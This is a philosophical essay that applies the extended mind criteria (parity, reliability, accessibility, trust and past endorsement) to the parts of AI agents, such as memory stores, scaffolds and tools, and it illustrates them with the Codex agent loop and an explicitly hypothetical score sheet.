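# When memory stores, tools, other models and human users count as part of one agent: applying the extended mind criteria to AI

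## The extended mind argument and the parts of an AI agent

The extended mind thesis holds that some of a person's mental states, such as beliefs, consist partly of things outside the person's body. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed it in *The extended mind* (1998), and their best-known example is a man who relies on a notebook because his memory is failing. They argue that whether the notebook is part of his mind depends on what it does for him and how he uses it, not on its material or location. This makes their test a natural one to try on AI agents, which people build from separable parts: a language model, the software that runs it, files the software can fetch, and other programs it can start. These parts may be on different computers and belong to different companies. We can ask which of them make up one agent, and whether the user ever forms one system with them,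 much as Clark and Chalmers asked whether the notebook was part of the man's mind.

### Turning shapes on a screen and in the head

Clark and Chalmers begin with a person at a computer screen who has to judge whether a shape would fit into a socket. In the first version, the person rotates the shape in imagination. In the second, the person can either do that or press a button that rotates the image on the screen, which is faster. In the third, set in a cyberpunk future, the person can choose between imagination and a neural implant that rotates the shape as fast as the computer did. The implant's work seems clearly to be part of the person's thinking. But pressing the button gets the same computation done, and the only obvious difference is that the implant is inside the skull. Treating the two cases differently for that reason would assume the answer, because whether the skull matters is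 what is in dispute.

The button exists in the video game Tetris, where shapes fall down the screen and the player turns and shifts them to fill gaps in the rows below. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, report that a player can turn a shape by 90 degrees on the screen in as little as 100 milliseconds, and they allow another 200 for selecting the button. They estimate that the same turn takes 800 to 1,200 milliseconds in imagination, which Clark and Chalmers give as about 1,000. The gap between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds is wide, even allowing for two caveats about the mental figure. It comes from a pilot test with only three players, who saw two shapes side by side and pressed a key to show whether they matched or were mirror images. Kirsh and Maglio also grant that a second mental turn of the same shape may be faster than the first.

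When and how often players press the button is better evidence that they use it to think than speed, which does not show this on its own. If players turned a shape only after working out where it should go, a shape with four orientations would need 1.5 turns on average (none, one, two or three, all equally likely). Players turned such shapes more than that. They occasionally turned a shape within 100 milliseconds of its appearance, before all of it was visible. They were also more likely to turn a partly hidden shape when the visible part could belong to more than one shape, and turning it revealed the hidden squares 150 to 300 milliseconds sooner than waiting would have.

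Kirsh and Maglio call a physical action *epistemic* if its primary function is to improve cognition by reducing the memory a mental computation needs, the number of steps it takes, or its chance of error. Turning a shape to find out whether it would fit a slot is an epistemic action. An action is *pragmatic* if its primary function is to bring the agent closer to a physical goal, as when the agent turns the shape so that it will drop into the slot.

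Later data make Tetris a weaker example than it seemed in 1998. Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, logged 173 games by 59 players and found hardly any epistemic actions unless they defined them loosely. Kirsh and Maglio had claimed that players make more of them as they improve, but experts in the newer data made few by any definition. Destefano and colleagues also exclude very early rotations, because players cannot work out by thinking what squares have yet to appear. But they accept that epistemic actions exist, and the philosophical argument needs only some cases in which a person rotates the shape on the screen to avoid rotating it mentally.

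Clark and Chalmers draw a general rule from such cases. Philosophers now call it the *parity principle*, which says that if a process in the world would count as cognitive if it happened in the head, it counts as cognitive where it is. Philosophers dispute both the principle and the conditions that Clark and Chalmers go on to describe. The player and the computer form what Clark and Chalmers call a *coupled system*. Each influences the other and together they govern behaviour, so removing the computer lowers performance much as removing part of the brain would.

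To the objection that thinking is conscious and nothing on the screen is, Clark and Chalmers reply that much of what the brain does in retrieving a memory or understanding a sentence is not conscious either. They have more sympathy for the objection that people always have their brains with them but not their pocket calculators. They think this shows that the link between person and thing has to be reliable, but that links to outside things sometimes are, as with the stereotypical engineer of the past who wore a slide rule on his belt wherever he went. The brain is not always available either, since people sleep and get drunk.

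### Otto, Inga and Twin Otto

The discussion so far concerns *extended cognition*, the claim that some cognitive processes run partly outside the organism. A person could accept this claim and still hold that beliefs and desires are all in the brain. The *extended mind* is the stronger claim that mental states such as beliefs can consist partly of things outside the organism. Not everyone separates the terms this way; the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Extended cognition* covers both states and processes. Clark and Chalmers argue for the stronger claim about beliefs but allow that experiences may be wholly internal.

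The extended mind argument relies on the idea that people have beliefs even when they aren't thinking about them. In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute. The belief may be *occurrent*, or at the front of her mind, while she watches a sparrow take a dust bath. The rest of the time it is a *standing* belief, stored until the right prompt brings it up. Nearly everything a person believes at any given moment is standing. On the usual view, standing and occurrent beliefs play the same role in action, in that someone who believes a thing tends to act as if it were true.

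Inga hears from a friend about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. She recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She had a standing belief that it was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. He too hears about the exhibition, finds the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, like Inga, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because his notebook plays the same role for him that memory plays for her.

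A more cautious description is that Otto believes only that the notebook contains the address, and forms a belief about the museum's location when he reads it. Clark and Chalmers object that this description takes "one step too many", though they do not call it incoherent. Otto uses the notebook for almost everything, so every explanation of what he does would need an extra clause about the notebook, and nobody explains Inga's walk to the museum by citing her beliefs about her own memory.

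"The Extended Mind" then adds Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto inside the skin but once mistakenly wrote 51st Street in his notebook as the museum's address. Twin Otto walks to 51st Street. The natural explanation is that he believes the museum is there. If so, two people with identical brains have different beliefs because their notebooks differ.

Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge had already argued that what a person believes can depend on things outside the head. A man's beliefs about water, for example, depend on what the stuff around him has been all his life. But the twins in their thought experiments behave alike, because the outside difference lies far back in their histories and has no effect when they act. Otto and his twin, by contrast, go to different streets because their notebooks give different addresses. Clark and Chalmers call their view *active externalism* because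 the notebook affects what Otto does at the time he acts.

An opponent has to find some difference between Otto and Inga other than where the information is stored. Clark and Chalmers consider several and reply to each. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto cannot use the notebook in the shower or in the dark, but Inga cannot use her memory while asleep either, and she keeps her beliefs. Although Otto's access is slow, a woman whose biological memory was slowed by an injury would still believe what she could retrieve from it. Someone who objects that Otto has to look at the page, as one looks at things in the outside world, is again assuming that the notebook is outside the system.

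### Four features of Otto's case

None of this makes every handy source of information part of a mind. Clark and Chalmers list what makes the notebook such a clear case:

1. It is a constant in Otto's life. Where the information in it would be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it (the *reliability condition*).
2. He can get at the information directly and without difficulty (the *accessibility condition*).
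3. When he retrieves something from it, he automatically endorses it (the *trust condition*).
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some time in the past, and it is there because he did (*past endorsement*).

Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether a belief must have been endorsed in the past, because people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without endorsing them. They say the other three features certainly play a crucial role.

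The case for calling something a belief weakens gradually as these features drop away. Clark and Chalmers give the example of a Filofax, a paper organiser. It resembles Otto's notebook if its owner rarely does anything relevant without consulting it, but its contents count less clearly as beliefs if the owner often acts without looking, or answers "I don't know" to a question that the Filofax would settle. They expected the Internet to fail on several counts unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting, though they thought that some files on a person's own computer might qualify. That judgment was about how people used the Internet in 1998, and it does not automatically apply to people who carry a search engine or a chatbot in their pocket. For cases in between, they allow that there may be no definite answer, or that the answer may depend on the standards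 used. They also allow that another person could fill the notebook's role.

To apply the test to new cases, it helps to distinguish the *subject*, the person or model whose mind or agency is supposed to extend, from the *candidate part*, the outside thing whose membership is in question. Otto is clearly the subject and his notebook the candidate part, but telling the two apart in an AI agent takes some knowledge of how the agent runs.

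### From weights to threads

The agent's central part is a large language model, a network that takes in text and produces a continuation. Training sets the model's *weights*, a very large collection of numbers that usually stay fixed while people use it. The model's *internal memory*, also called parametric memory, is the information it can produce from these weights without any text to draw on, such as the capital of France or the syntax of a programming language.

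The model works on *tokens*, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. Michael Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in Codex, the coding agent he works on at OpenAI. Every model has a *context window*, the maximum number of tokens it can use in a single call, including both input and output. The model retains nothing after a call ends. If a chatbot's answer fits with something the user typed ten minutes ago, that is because software sent the earlier text again. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory in AI agents, treat this statelessness as the main reason agents need memory mechanisms.

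That software is the *scaffold* (Bolin's word is "harness"). It builds the model's input and passes on its output. A model by itself only produces text, so it also needs the scaffold to affect anything beyond the conversation. When the output is a *tool call*, which is text in an agreed format that names a program and what to run it on, the scaffold runs the program, adds the result to the input and calls the model again. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists search engines, calculators, databases and simulators among the tools that agents call. Agents can also edit code or send messages to other agents.

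Many agents have an *external store* as well: files or a database outside the weights, from which the scaffold fetches text into the input. Luo and colleagues write the agent's next action as

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \mathcal{I}, o_t, m_t), \qquad m_t = \mathrm{Retrieve}(\mathcal{M}, o_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{I}$ for the standing instructions, $o_t$ for what the agent observes at step $t$, $\mathcal{M}$ for the whole memory store, and $m_t$ for the extract retrieved from it at that step. The model turns the instructions, observation and extract into probabilities for the possible actions, and the system samples one action. The whole store appears only in the second formula, so an entry that the system does not retrieve has no effect on the agent's action at that step, however relevant it is.

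Entries in a memory store can also change after they are written. Hu and colleagues distinguish three operations on a store. *Formation* selects what to keep from tool results, reasoning and feedback. *Evolution* merges duplicates, resolves conflicts between entries and discards what seems useless. *Retrieval* builds a query and returns the matching text, either at every step or only once at the start of the task, depending on the system. Some agents' stores come close to editing themselves, which Otto's notebook cannot do.

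An *instance* is one running copy of a model. A *thread* is one continuing conversation with its own memory. Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* why a thread often doesn't have an instance to itself. Successive messages in a conversation may go to servers in New York, Texas and California, while a single chip works on several people's conversations at once. A service may also switch models partway through a conversation, for instance from a standard model to one that reasons at greater length.

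Philosophers disagree about what a user is talking to. Chalmers, who co-wrote the 1998 paper, argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that it is a virtual entity bound to a conversation's memory thread, rather than the abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to identify it with the model as it takes part in one conversation, whatever hardware it runs on, so a change of model brings in a new individual. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) distinguishes the abstract model, a runtime execution, the thread and the scaffold, and adds that most chatbot users plausibly don't understand how AI is delivered well enough to make these distinctions.

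### One request from start to finish

Bolin follows a single request through Codex as it worked in January 2026. A programmer types "Add an architecture diagram to the README.md", the file that introduces a software project. The scaffold runs on the programmer's computer, and the model runs on a server elsewhere.

The scaffold puts together a long input before the model runs. The input begins with general instructions for the model and descriptions of the available tools, including one that runs commands on the programmer's computer, one for keeping a plan and one for searching the web. It then gives the rules on which folders the agent may write to and when it must ask permission, any standing instructions from the programmer, the name of the current folder and, last, the request. Bolin's example has no external store, but if it had one containing a note from an earlier job that this programmer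 likes diagrams in plain text, the scaffold would fetch the note and add it to the input. The server arranges the input into a single prompt, turns it into tokens and runs the model.

The first output consists of some reasoning and a tool call, a command to print the contents of the README. The scaffold runs the command, adds the reasoning, the call and the text of the file to the end of the earlier input, and sends everything to the model again. Because the new prompt begins with an exact copy of the old one, the server can reuse earlier computation. The next output may be another tool call, such as one that writes a diagram into the file, and the loop can repeat hundreds of times. It stops when the model produces a message for the user: "I added a diagram to explain the client/server architecture."

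The programmer replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed. The scaffold sends the entire history, ending with this complaint. The instance that receives it may be different from the one that drew the diagram, and its weights contain no information about the diagram or the programmer. It can continue the work because the history is in its input.

When a conversation passes a certain length, Codex *compacts* it to fit the context window, replacing the history with a shorter list of items. In an early version, the model wrote the replacement as a summary in ordinary prose. The later version includes an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation. The scaffold sends this item back with each new request, though the programmer cannot read it.

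When the programmer stops for the day, the weights have not changed since the morning, and no instance is still working on the request. The diagram is in the README. The scaffold has the thread's history, or the compacted version that replaced it, and can send it again with the next message. If the scaffold wrote to the external store, the store has a new line about bike sheds.

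## Stating the question and testing for equal function

Suppose Codex does have an external store, and the programmer comes back the next morning and asks for another diagram. The scaffold fetches an old note that this programmer likes plain-text diagrams, and the model draws one. We can't tell whether the note is part of the agent's memory until we know which agent is meant. The first step in applying the extended mind criteria is therefore to name the subject, the candidate part, the process or state in question, and the period. With Otto all four are obvious, so hardly anyone states them.

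### Naming the subject, the part, the state and the period

If the subject is the weights, the answer is no. The same weights serve every customer, and other customers' stores may contain notes with the opposite preference, so it makes little sense to say that the weights remember all of them. The weights also do nothing with a note until a computer runs them on it.

An instance runs with the note in its input, and the note affects what it draws, so there is a case for counting the note as part of the instance's process for working out the diagram. But the instance had no connection with the note yesterday and will have none after the call ends, so it is hard to see how the note could be one of its standing memories.

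If the subject is the whole product, meaning the model, scaffold and store together, the note is part of the subject by definition. Asking whether it extends the agent would be like asking whether Inga's brain extends Inga. We can still ask whether the note works as memory or is just a record, like a log file nobody reads. The things that might extend the agent are now those outside the product, such as the README on the programmer's computer.

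It is easy to switch subjects without noticing. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) discuss Digital Andy, a chatbot they built to answer questions using passages from Clark's writings. They first define Digital Andy as the model together with the retrieved passages, but later use the name for the model alone, which they judge not to be an extended system. They also point out that the app fetches the passages, calls the model and receives its answer, so one could just as well treat the app as the subject and the model as one of its parts.

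In the Codex example, the candidate part is the note. The rest of the store may contain thousands of entries that the scaffold never fetches, and a conclusion about the note does not automatically apply to them.

It also matters whether the question is about a process, such as working out how to draw the diagram, or a state, such as remembering what the programmer likes. Drayson (2010), in *Extended cognition and the metaphysics of mind*, points out that the features Clark and Chalmers list for Otto's notebook are features of standing beliefs, which are states. A process such as turning a shape on a screen can therefore be cognitive without having them.

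Akagi (2009) notes that one later version of the parity principle counts an outside thing as part of the cognitive process only "for that time". A spreadsheet might be part of someone's reasoning for an afternoon but not part of their mind for the rest of the year.

With all four named, the question might be whether this note is part of what the model remembers about the programmer's tastes. "The model" here means the model as the scaffold runs it for this programmer, and the period runs from the day the scaffold wrote the note until someone deletes it. This takes longer to state, but people who disagree about the answer will be answering the same question.

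### A test made in ignorance of location

The next step is to apply the parity principle, using the method Wheeler explains in *Breaking the Waves*. We start with a system spread over brain, body and world, and work out what the outside part contributes. We then imagine a second system, entirely in the head, in which an inner part makes the same contribution. If that inner part would count as part of the person's mental machinery, the outside part counts too.

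To apply the principle, we consider what we would say about someone whose head contained something that worked like a notebook. Clark describes this as a "veil of metabolic ignorance", meaning that we should judge what the thing does as if we did not know whether biology had produced it. Critics have often applied the principle backwards, by checking whether notebooks work like brains. The philosopher O'Brien objected in 1998 that a notebook stores separate sentences, like a database, while the brain probably spreads information over many connections, as a neural network does. Brains can therefore generalise to new cases, and they get gradually worse with damage, whereas a notebook just loses a page. But the principle does not require notebooks to work like brains. Rowlands thinks that every critic has misread it as a test of similarity to inner processes.

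For software, we can often carry out the thought experiment. An engineer can copy the store from a rented database to the server that runs the model, and the agent will behave as before, perhaps a little faster. Anyone who would call the store memory after the move but not before is judging by location. Vold (2017), in *Location, location, location*, takes the extended mind thesis to be only about where mental states can be, so it does not depend on any view about what they can be made of. If that is right, the thesis avoids many objections, but we still need another way to decide whether the store was memory in either place.

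Moving something into the head, such as the stone in Akagi's example, does not make it cognitive. So the test needs a basis for judging whether the imagined inner part is cognitive. Clark uses common sense, our rough idea of what belongs to thinking rather than to, say, digestion. Wheeler doubts that this will work, because common sense takes thinking to happen in the head. If creationists stole the notebook in which Darwin sketched his tree of life, people would not think that part of his mind was missing. The example would be better if Darwin had needed his notebook as badly as Otto needs his. Still, Wadham also argues, in *Common-Sense Functionalism and the Extended Mind*, that the common-sense account of mental states that Clark relies on does not imply that minds extend.

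### The problem of grain

Most philosophers think the parity argument relies on *functionalism*, though Vold disagrees. Functionalism is the view that something is a belief or a memory because of its role (what causes it and what it causes), not its material. We can describe a role in more or less detail, which creates the problem of grain. Notebooks, filing cabinets and hard disks all have memory if memory is anything that stores information and gives it back, but none of them does if memory is what psychologists find when they study human memory.

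Robert Rupert has made the best-known case that the details matter. In one kind of experiment he describes, people memorise a list of married couples. The experimenter then says that everyone on the list has divorced and remarried, and asks the participants to learn the new couples. They learn these more slowly than the first list because their memories of the old pairs interfere. Psychologists call this *negative transfer*. Someone who writes both lists in a notebook doesn't have this problem, because she can simply read from the second list.

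Rupert's other main example is the *generation effect*. Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower had one group of people read sentences that linked pairs of words, such as "The cow chased the ball", while a second group made up their own. The second group was better at recalling "ball" when they later saw "cow". With a notebook, it should make no difference who composed the sentence, because the reader only has to find the page.

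Rupert also points out that people in a conversation keep track of what everyone has said so far, while a person who did this on paper would have to leaf through their notes before each reply. He concludes that human memory and outside records are different kinds of thing. A "generic memory" defined to cover both would imply that somebody who lived in a library remembered every book in it. He thinks such a broad category would explain very little, because how well that person answers questions depends on how they retrieve the information.

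This does not refute the parity principle as Clark means it, because a person whose memory showed no negative transfer would still have a memory, and probably a better one. But Clark and Chalmers also claim that the concept of belief is more useful in explanation when it is broad enough to include Otto's notebook. Rupert's examples weaken this claim, because anyone who wants to predict how Otto will do on the list of couples needs to know that he is using a notebook.

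An AI agent's memory store can be more like human memory than paper is. Many stores return the entries closest in meaning to a query. If a programmer used to prefer image files and now prefers plain text, both notes are close to any query about diagrams, and the store may return the old one instead of the new one. This is a little like negative transfer, and Rupert allows that someone might build an external store with such features. However, a developer can fix the problem by deleting the old note, while a person can't choose to delete the name of a friend's first wife from memory.

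### Sprevak's Martians

Mark Sprevak argues that functionalists cannot rely on a fine-grained description of memory. Most of them want to allow that a Martian with no neurons could have beliefs. A description that included human reaction times or the generation effect would probably exclude the Martian, so the description has to be coarse. In an example that Drayson quotes, Sprevak imagines a Martian that stores information as ink marks inside its body and makes new marks when it learns something. If those marks are the Martian's beliefs, then by parity the marks in Otto's notebook are Otto's beliefs.

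So far this supports Clark and Chalmers. But we can imagine Martians as strange as we like. If one had a memory that worked like a library, the libraries people use would be part of their memories. Sprevak's most extreme example is a program on his desktop computer that calculates the Mayan calendar 5,000 years into the future. He has never run it and does not know it is there. A Martian could have the same program in its head through an accident of its genes and never use it. If the program is one of the Martian's mental processes, Sprevak's copy is one of his. By the same reasoning, if Codex has a mind, it would include every program on the programmer's computer that Codex could run but never has.

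Sprevak finds this absurd and blames functionalism. He thinks Clark and Chalmers must either accept functionalism, along with minds that include almost everything, or give up extended cognition. He argues that requiring the program to be reliably used, easily accessed and trusted would not help, because plenty of inner cognition fails those conditions. For example, people rarely use the mental resources behind outstanding creativity, have no direct access to their visual system's information about the position of their eyes, and do not automatically endorse what they imagine.

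Drayson replies that these conditions describe standing beliefs, so imagination's failure to meet them does not matter. Drayson admits that defenders of extended cognition then need a separate list of features for every other kind of mental state. Akagi thinks Sprevak conflates extended cognition with the stronger claim about mental states. *Functionalist Interrelations among Human Psychological States Inter Se, Ditto for Martians* distinguishes what it takes to be a mental state at all from what it takes to be a human belief. A Martian's ink marks interact with the Martian's other states, but Otto's notebook would have to interact in the right way with Otto's other states, which it may not do.

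Drayson also reports a reply from Wheeler, who thinks Sprevak draws too much from the intuition about Martians. The original intuition was only that a creature made of different stuff could have mental states like ours, which does not imply that everything inside a Martian's head is cognitive. This seems enough to answer the Mayan calendar example. It is a weaker answer to the library example, because a Martian that regularly consulted an inner library would surely be remembering things, and some people regularly consult real libraries.

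### A parity principle for internalists

*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* reverses the parity principle and concludes that only conscious thought is mental. It argues that if we would firmly deny that a process was cognitive when it happened outside the head, then it is not cognitive inside the head either. People do not ordinarily regard an address in a notebook as a mental state. So the address stored in Inga's brain is not one, and she has no belief about where the museum is until it comes to mind. Similarly, a screen that shows a Tetris player a rotated shape is not part of the player's mind, so an implant that does the same job is not part of it either.

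Like the original, this internalist principle gives no weight to whether something is inside the skull, and its conclusion is about as far from common sense as the original's. People will prefer whichever principle fits their existing view of whether minds can extend. The paper concludes that Clark and Chalmers beg the question by choosing theirs.

That is a fair objection to using parity as a proof. There are reasons to prefer the original principle. If we give up standing beliefs, people in dreamless sleep believe nothing, and everyday explanations of behaviour need a lot of rewriting. But someone who thinks the mind is just consciousness may accept those consequences. Both principles require equal treatment, which is useful with AI. If a fact in a model's weights and a fact in its store do the same job, they should get the same verdict, though neither principle determines whether that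 verdict is yes or no.

### Parts that complement the brain

Some philosophers think that looking for sameness was a mistake. John Sutton calls the parity arguments the first wave of work on extended cognition, and belongs to a second wave that emphasises *complementarity*. In this view, outside parts need not copy what the brain does, and are often valuable because they do something else. Paper helps with long multiplication because the figures stay put while the person works on them. Clark was already leaning this way in 1998, when he replied to O'Brien that extension did not require similar function, and that the more interesting argument was about how brains and outside things with different strengths work together.

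Language models with tools fit this description well. In an example that Smart and colleagues quote, OpenAI's GPT-3 correctly solved x + 4 = 10 but gave 50000 as the answer to x + 40000 = 100000. A pocket calculator can do the subtraction perfectly, though it cannot write a sentence. But Smart and colleagues could not reproduce the mistake with a later version of ChatGPT, so whether a tool complements a model depends on the model. If a tool had to complement the model to be part of the agent, a calculator would stop being part of it once the model got better at arithmetic, which would be strange.

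Wheeler has a more basic objection. He considers William Bechtel's account of formal reasoning, in which people combine a neural network in the head, which is good at recognising patterns, with external symbols that have a structure the network lacks. Someone who holds the *embedded view*, that minds depend heavily on outside aids but don't include them, can accept this account and say that the network does the thinking and the symbols are only aids. The differences between the network and the symbols make that position easier to defend.

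Wheeler thinks that both waves are missing a *mark of the cognitive*, a scientific account of what makes something part of a cognitive system, regardless of where it is. To show that there could be one, he borrows Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's hypothesis that a suitably organised system for combining symbols according to rules has the means for intelligent action. Newell and Simon had the brain in mind, but Bechtel's network and the symbols outside it arguably form such a system together, so the symbols would count as cognitive too. Clark expects any such mark to favour the brain, because scientists will work it out from examples they already accept. Wheeler's example is a decent answer to that objection, though he does not claim that the hypothesis is true.

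Testing whether something combines symbols according to rules would not help much with AI agents. Many ordinary programs do this, so the tools might qualify before anyone connected a model to them.

### The missing comparison in AI

Parity is easier to apply to people because almost everyone agrees that Inga remembers the address, and the question is whether Otto is enough like her. We have no such agreed case for language models. Smart and colleagues say it is "far from clear" that we should credit Digital Andy with beliefs or knowledge, although they note that researchers increasingly talk about language models in this way.

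We also have to choose what to compare the store with. It looks quite different from the model's own internal memory, because the weights affect every output without being looked up, whereas the scaffold has to fetch a note first. But in one clear respect, the store resembles human memory more than the weights do. Inga remembers things that happened to her, and only the store contains anything about this particular programmer.

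The answer is conditional for now. If a model remembers a fact when it produces it from its weights, there is a case for saying that it also remembers a fact stored in a note that serves the same function. If it does not, comparing the note to the weights gives no reason to count the note as memory, though the model and store together might still qualify in some other way.

In 2004, Rupert used AI as evidence against extended cognition. He said that researchers wanted self-contained systems that could work in many environments, and asked whether they would now have to build an environment to travel around with each one. Developers have since done something close to this by supplying scaffolds, tools and stores along with the model. What AI developers choose to build therefore no longer supports his view, though he could still say that these additions are aids the model uses.

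### Extended computation

Smart and colleagues suggest that anyone who dislikes calling language models cognitive can speak of *extended computation* instead. The model is then a computational system, and fetching text from the store is part of a computation that runs partly outside the model. They think this change should have little effect on the argument. Other philosophers have applied similar ideas to non-cognitive processes, such as swimming in bluefin tuna and digestion in some insects. Clark has used the phrase "extended computing" for neural networks that can read from and write to a separate memory, and can use that memory to work out routes on the London Underground.

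This approach is useful because engineers can check whether the note was in the input, and whether removing it changes the diagram, without first deciding whether the model thinks.

However, every program in a system like Codex computes. Even the program that bills the programmer does, and it would still compute if someone moved it inside the model. So if we replace "cognitive" with "computational" in the parity principle, practically every piece of software counts as part of the agent. We can fix this by counting only computation that contributes to a particular task, such as working out the next command. That excludes the billing program. The software that carries the prompt to the server is a harder case, because without it there would be no command.

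The proposal also gives up the claim about beliefs, which was the point of Otto's story. Akagi says a functionalist can pick out a role either by the computation that something takes part in or by its place in the subject's reasoning. Akagi's argument uses computational roles and supports only a modest version of extended cognition. Showing that a note took part in a computation does not show that anyone believed it. Smart and colleagues are probably right that little changes if we only care about how the agent produced the diagram. But Twin Otto, whose notebook had the wrong street, was mistaken about where the museum was. If the programmer's note is out of date, a computational description can include only that the system ran on an old input and drew the wrong kind of diagram.

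## Testing for reliability, access and trust

A note that could serve as a memory may not actually do so. The agent may rarely look up the note about plain-text diagrams, or may look it up and then draw another kind of diagram. So the second step is to find out how the agent uses the note, and the obvious things to check are the four features of Otto's notebook.

In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark later dropped the criterion of past endorsement and kept the other three, which he describes as rough and ready. He judges that they exclude a book in his home library and Google on a mobile phone, and include Otto's notebook and the implant that rotates shapes.

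### What to count

The reliability condition excludes things that the subject could use but usually doesn't, though it does not require constant use. Record and Miller explain this in *Taking iPhone Seriously* with a wristwatch, whose wearer does not always know the time but can always find it out. For an AI agent, we can measure how often it consults its memory store when the store contains something relevant. Someone other than the agent has to identify those occasions, because if we count only the times the agent searched the store, the rate will always be 100%.

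Some scaffolds search the store before every step, so the figure is 100% by design. This shouldn't disqualify the notes, since the museum's address may come to Inga without her trying to recall it. But the figure now measures the scaffold more than the model. If the scaffold searches only at the start of a task, it will miss a note that becomes relevant at the fortieth step, and the figure will fall even though the model hasn't changed.

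The accessibility condition excludes information that takes real effort to reach. It can be tested by measuring how often an attempted read succeeds and how long it takes. A search that returns the wrong note has failed even if the log shows no error, so the log alone will overstate how often reads succeed. *Dimensions of integration in embedded and extended cognitive systems* (Heersmink, 2014) also separates the ease of operating a thing from the ease of understanding its contents. A note that reads "use the second option, as discussed" is easy to fetch but useless to an instance with no record of the discussion. Clark doubts that small differences in speed matter, and asks whether we would really deny beliefs to an alien whose recall was fractionally slower than ours.

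The trust condition requires the agent to automatically endorse what it reads, which excludes sources it treats as advisers. The simplest measure is how often the agent acts on what it has read, but this can mislead in two ways. The agent may have checked a note against something else before acting, so the engineer also needs to record any such checks. The agent might also have done the same thing without the note. If the note records a preference, the engineer can test this by replacing it with the opposite preference and seeing whether the agent acts differently.

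The past endorsement condition would exclude information that somebody else put in the store. Rupert's example shows why one might want to keep it. Otto can always reach a directory assistance operator, often calls, and believes whatever number he hears. The other three conditions alone seem to imply that Otto knows everyone's phone number. A test of software should record who wrote each entry, whether that was the programmer, the model, a program that summarises old conversations, or a stranger whose web page the agent saved. Heersmink describes an Australian television commercial in which a parent shops with a list on a smartphone while a child at home adds things to it. An agent's store can have the same problem if several people or programs can write to it.

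Even an accurate record of authorship may not show whether the agent endorsed an entry. The instance that reads a note is often not the one that wrote it, so the endorsement condition only makes sense if the agent lasts longer than an instance. When software merges two notes, it may produce a sentence that neither the programmer nor the model ever accepted. Record and Miller make a similar point about personalised maps, where an algorithm selects what to show and nobody endorses the result. One could relax the condition by letting a person endorse a source as a whole or letting other people do the endorsing. Record and Miller reply that someone who relies on information they never accepted has more reason to check it, which makes the trust condition harder to meet.

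### An invented score sheet

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an engineer picks 100 decisions for which both an agent's notes and the web contained relevant information, and tallies what the agent did.

| | Notes | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant decisions | 100 | 100 |
| Consulted | 90 | 30 |
| Read successfully | 88 | 28 |
| Acted on | 80 | 14 |
| Consulted, as a share of relevant decisions | 90% | 30% |
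| Read, as a share of those consulted | 98% | 93% |
| Acted on, as a share of those read | 91% | 50% |
| Acted on, as a share of relevant decisions | 80% | 14% |

The sources differ most in how often the agent consults them. It skipped the web in 70 of 100 decisions, which counts against search on the reliability condition. The engineer would want to know why. The scaffold may require permission for each search, or the model may answer from its weights without searching. The ten decisions in which the agent didn't consult its notes need the same scrutiny, because a note it read a minute earlier may still be in its input, in which case it has no more need to reread the note than Inga has to recall the address at every street corner.

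The two sources differ little in access. Each had two failed reads, and with so few failures the gap between 98% and 93% could easily be chance. If search plays a small part in what this agent does, slow or broken retrieval is not the reason, so a faster search engine probably wouldn't change much.

The agent acted on 91% of the notes it read but only half of the search results. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that it treats its notes more like memory and the web more like advice. The table doesn't show whether the agent checked the notes before acting on them. If it first compared all 80 notes it acted on with the programmer's files, it didn't endorse any of them automatically. The table also doesn't show who wrote the notes, so we can't tell whether the agent endorsed them in the past.

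Whether the notes count as part of the agent's memory depends on the rule we choose. If we require at least 85% on each of the three steps, the notes pass, with 90%, 98% and 91%. If we require instead that the agent act on its notes in at least 85% of relevant decisions, they fail, because the three rates multiply to 80%. Nothing in the philosophical literature favours either rule, or a threshold of 85% over 75%. Clark asks only that the resource be "typically invoked" and its contents "more-or-less automatically endorsed". In his fullest statement, the information should be typically trusted and should guide choice and reasoning in roughly the usual ways, closely enough that the agent could live among people without constant misunderstandings. He doesn't see how to make this stricter without taking human beings as the standard.

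Using humans as the standard might not help anyway. *Is external memory memory?* (2012) draws on research into forgetting and how people judge their own memories to argue that biological memory fails most of the four conditions. A strict threshold could therefore exclude even Inga, who relies on her biological memory.

Comparing the notes with the model's internal memory is more useful, because parity requires that comparison. If the model abandons about a tenth of the answers it first produces from its weights, then by acting on 91% of its notes it treats the two roughly equally. The comparison still doesn't give a yes or no answer. Web search, at 14%, looks like a poor candidate for standing memory by any of these methods. It could still have been part of the agent's reasoning in the 14 decisions where it made a difference, because processes don't have to meet the conditions for standing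 beliefs.

### Trust and good judgment

Trust is often the deciding criterion. Clark rejects mobile Google on that ground alone, and Parsell (2006) treats automatic endorsement as the most critical condition. The reasoning is that a source someone accepts by default is on a par with an internal source, whereas information that needs a lot of cross-checking is unlike any information inside the mind.

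The philosopher Kim Sterelny objected that other people can tamper with notebooks. Because animals deceive one another, they need safeguards for perception that they don't need for signals inside their own bodies. Clark replies that people often lower these safeguards. In experiments on *change blindness*, viewers fail to notice large changes in a film clip while they are attending to something else. Clark thinks this happens because the brain treats the visible scene as a stable store and doesn't keep checking it. Otto treats his notebook the same way. But Clark concedes that if Otto noticed someone tampering with the notebook and became cautious, it would stop being a proper part of his cognitive system.

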